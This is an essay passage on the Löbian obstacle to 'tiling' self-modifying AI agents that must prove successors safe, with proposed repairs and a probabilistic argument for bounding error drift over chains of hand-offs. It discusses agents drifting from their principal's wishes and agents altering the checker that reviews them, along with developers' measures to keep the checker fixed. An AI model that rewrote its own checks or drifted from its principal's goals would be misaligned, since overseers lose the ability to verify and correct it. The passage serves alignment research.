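Agents must check for the same property they have themselves, which is hard even in theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A property tiles if agents that have it are content to build successors that also have it, so that it repeats like the pattern on a tiled floor.

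Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule in the same theory, but it can't check the successor's actions one by one because it doesn't know what they will be. Under what Demski and colleagues call the Vingean principle, an account of trust must allow for successors whose actions their makers can't predict. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also treats an agent's reasoning about its future versions as a problem to solve before such agents exist.

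The agent therefore has to approve the successor's judgement in general. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) contrasts this with approving a single action. The agent must be able to prove, for every statement φ that the successor might rely on:

if T proves φ, then φ is true.

Löb's theorem says that a theory of the usual kind can prove "if φ is provable in this theory, then φ is true" only if it can prove φ. If the agent could prove that sentence for every φ, it could prove every φ, including both "deleting the backups is safe" and "deleting the backups is not safe". Its theory would be inconsistent and its proofs worthless. So the agent can't give general approval to a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

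An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₂₁ can approve a successor that uses T₂₀, which can approve one that uses T₁₉. After 21 hand-offs, the agent has only T₀ and can't approve a successor that also uses T₀.

Replacing vague words with exact ones is not enough to stop drift, because this loss does not depend on vagueness. Even though each theory is exactly defined and every agent may be perfectly loyal, the chain loses one level of trust at every hand-off until none is left, much as Williamson's developer loses a layer of knowledge.

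The problem also arises outside theories of arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives it from three common assumptions about belief: an agent believes the consequences it can draw by modus ponens, believes that it has the beliefs it has (the KK principle applied to belief), and believes whatever its logic proves. If the agent can also form sentences about its own beliefs, Löb's theorem follows, and several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent.

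### Proposed repairs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered two constructions, which *Paradoxes of rational agency* describes as infinite sequences of agents. In each sequence, every agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power.

An induction hypothesis can be vulnerable to the procrastination paradox, in which someone has to press a button eventually. The first agent proves that its successor will either press the button or build another agent that will get it pressed, so it leaves the job to the successor. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, even though each agent has a justification for leaving it to the next.

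The other construction, parametric polymorphism, uses an unspecified number κ (kappa). An agent assumes that κ is greater than zero and trusts its successor's conclusions for a value one lower than its own. Because κ has no stated value, all the agents can use the same theory. According to a comment under *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, no agent will discover that κ has run out, because agents never discover anything about κ, and each can always build another like itself. But conclusions about distant successors still depend on κ being large enough, which the theory doesn't prove.

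*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* instead changes the logic, proposing two systems that avoid the obstacle and are meant to still reasonably model human-like knowledge and belief.

Another approach uses probabilities instead of proof. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and Demski and colleagues build on this. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, so each agent does, roughly, whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action.

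The assumptions are strong. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, and it cannot force a further modification. The agent must also know how valuable its best choice will be before it knows which choice that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe their results as sketches and call the limits on self-modification obviously severe.

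The conclusion also allows drift, because an agent that doesn't strictly prefer a change might still be indifferent to it, and a long series of such changes could take the agent arbitrarily far from where it started. Like the theorem by Everitt and colleagues, the conclusion concerns only the agent's own goals, not the original principal's.

Developers can avoid some of the difficulty by preventing agents from changing the checker. *Paradoxes of rational agency* mentions restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. Wu and colleagues don't let any change under review alter the evaluation, the test data or the record of the error budget. The agents then don't have to prove that later checkers are reliable, because the checker stays the same. This may be the most practical repair, but a fixed checker has the same limits as a saved copy of the first agent.

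Current AI systems don't wait for a proof before they act, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't stop them from delegating. The obstacle matters to a developer who wants to prove that a chain is safe, because she can't assume that each agent can vouch for the next agent's reasoning.

### The argument rewritten

With these requirements, the three-line argument becomes longer. Suppose an agent is *fit* if it meets two conditions:

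- It scores at most 0.12, measured from the original principal's wishes.
- It can and will carry out an agreed hand-off procedure. This procedure removes at least a fifth of the inherited error, adds at most 0.02, and checks that the successor can and will carry out the same procedure.

For a chain of n hand-offs, the argument is:

(1) The first agent is fit, except with probability p₀.

(2) If an agent is fit, its successor is fit too, except with probability pₖ at hand-off k.

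(3) p₀ + p₁ + … + pₙ is at most 1%.

(4) Every fit agent is clearly acceptable.

(5) So, with probability at least 99%, every agent in the chain is clearly acceptable.

The conclusion follows from the premises whichever theory of vagueness is correct. The table shows what supports each part.

| Part of the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| If the procedure works, the successor scores at most 0.116 | arithmetic |
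| The chance of any failure is at most the sum of the separate chances | proof |
| Every fit agent is clearly acceptable | the principal's judgement of which scores are clearly acceptable |
| The first agent is fit | evidence from tests against the principal's wishes |
| The procedure removes a fifth of the error and adds at most 0.02 | evidence from measured hand-offs |
| Successors can and will repeat the procedure | evidence from the hand-offs that successors make themselves |
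| The chances of failure total at most 1% | evidence from enough representative tests |

For a chain of 20 hand-offs, premise (3) allows an average failure chance of about 0.05% for the first agent and for each hand-off. Showing that a hand-off meets this limit takes about 6,300 representative trials without a failure, by the usual statistical standards. In each trial the developer would have to let the new agent build its own successor, because the developer might not learn until then whether the agent is willing to repeat the procedure.
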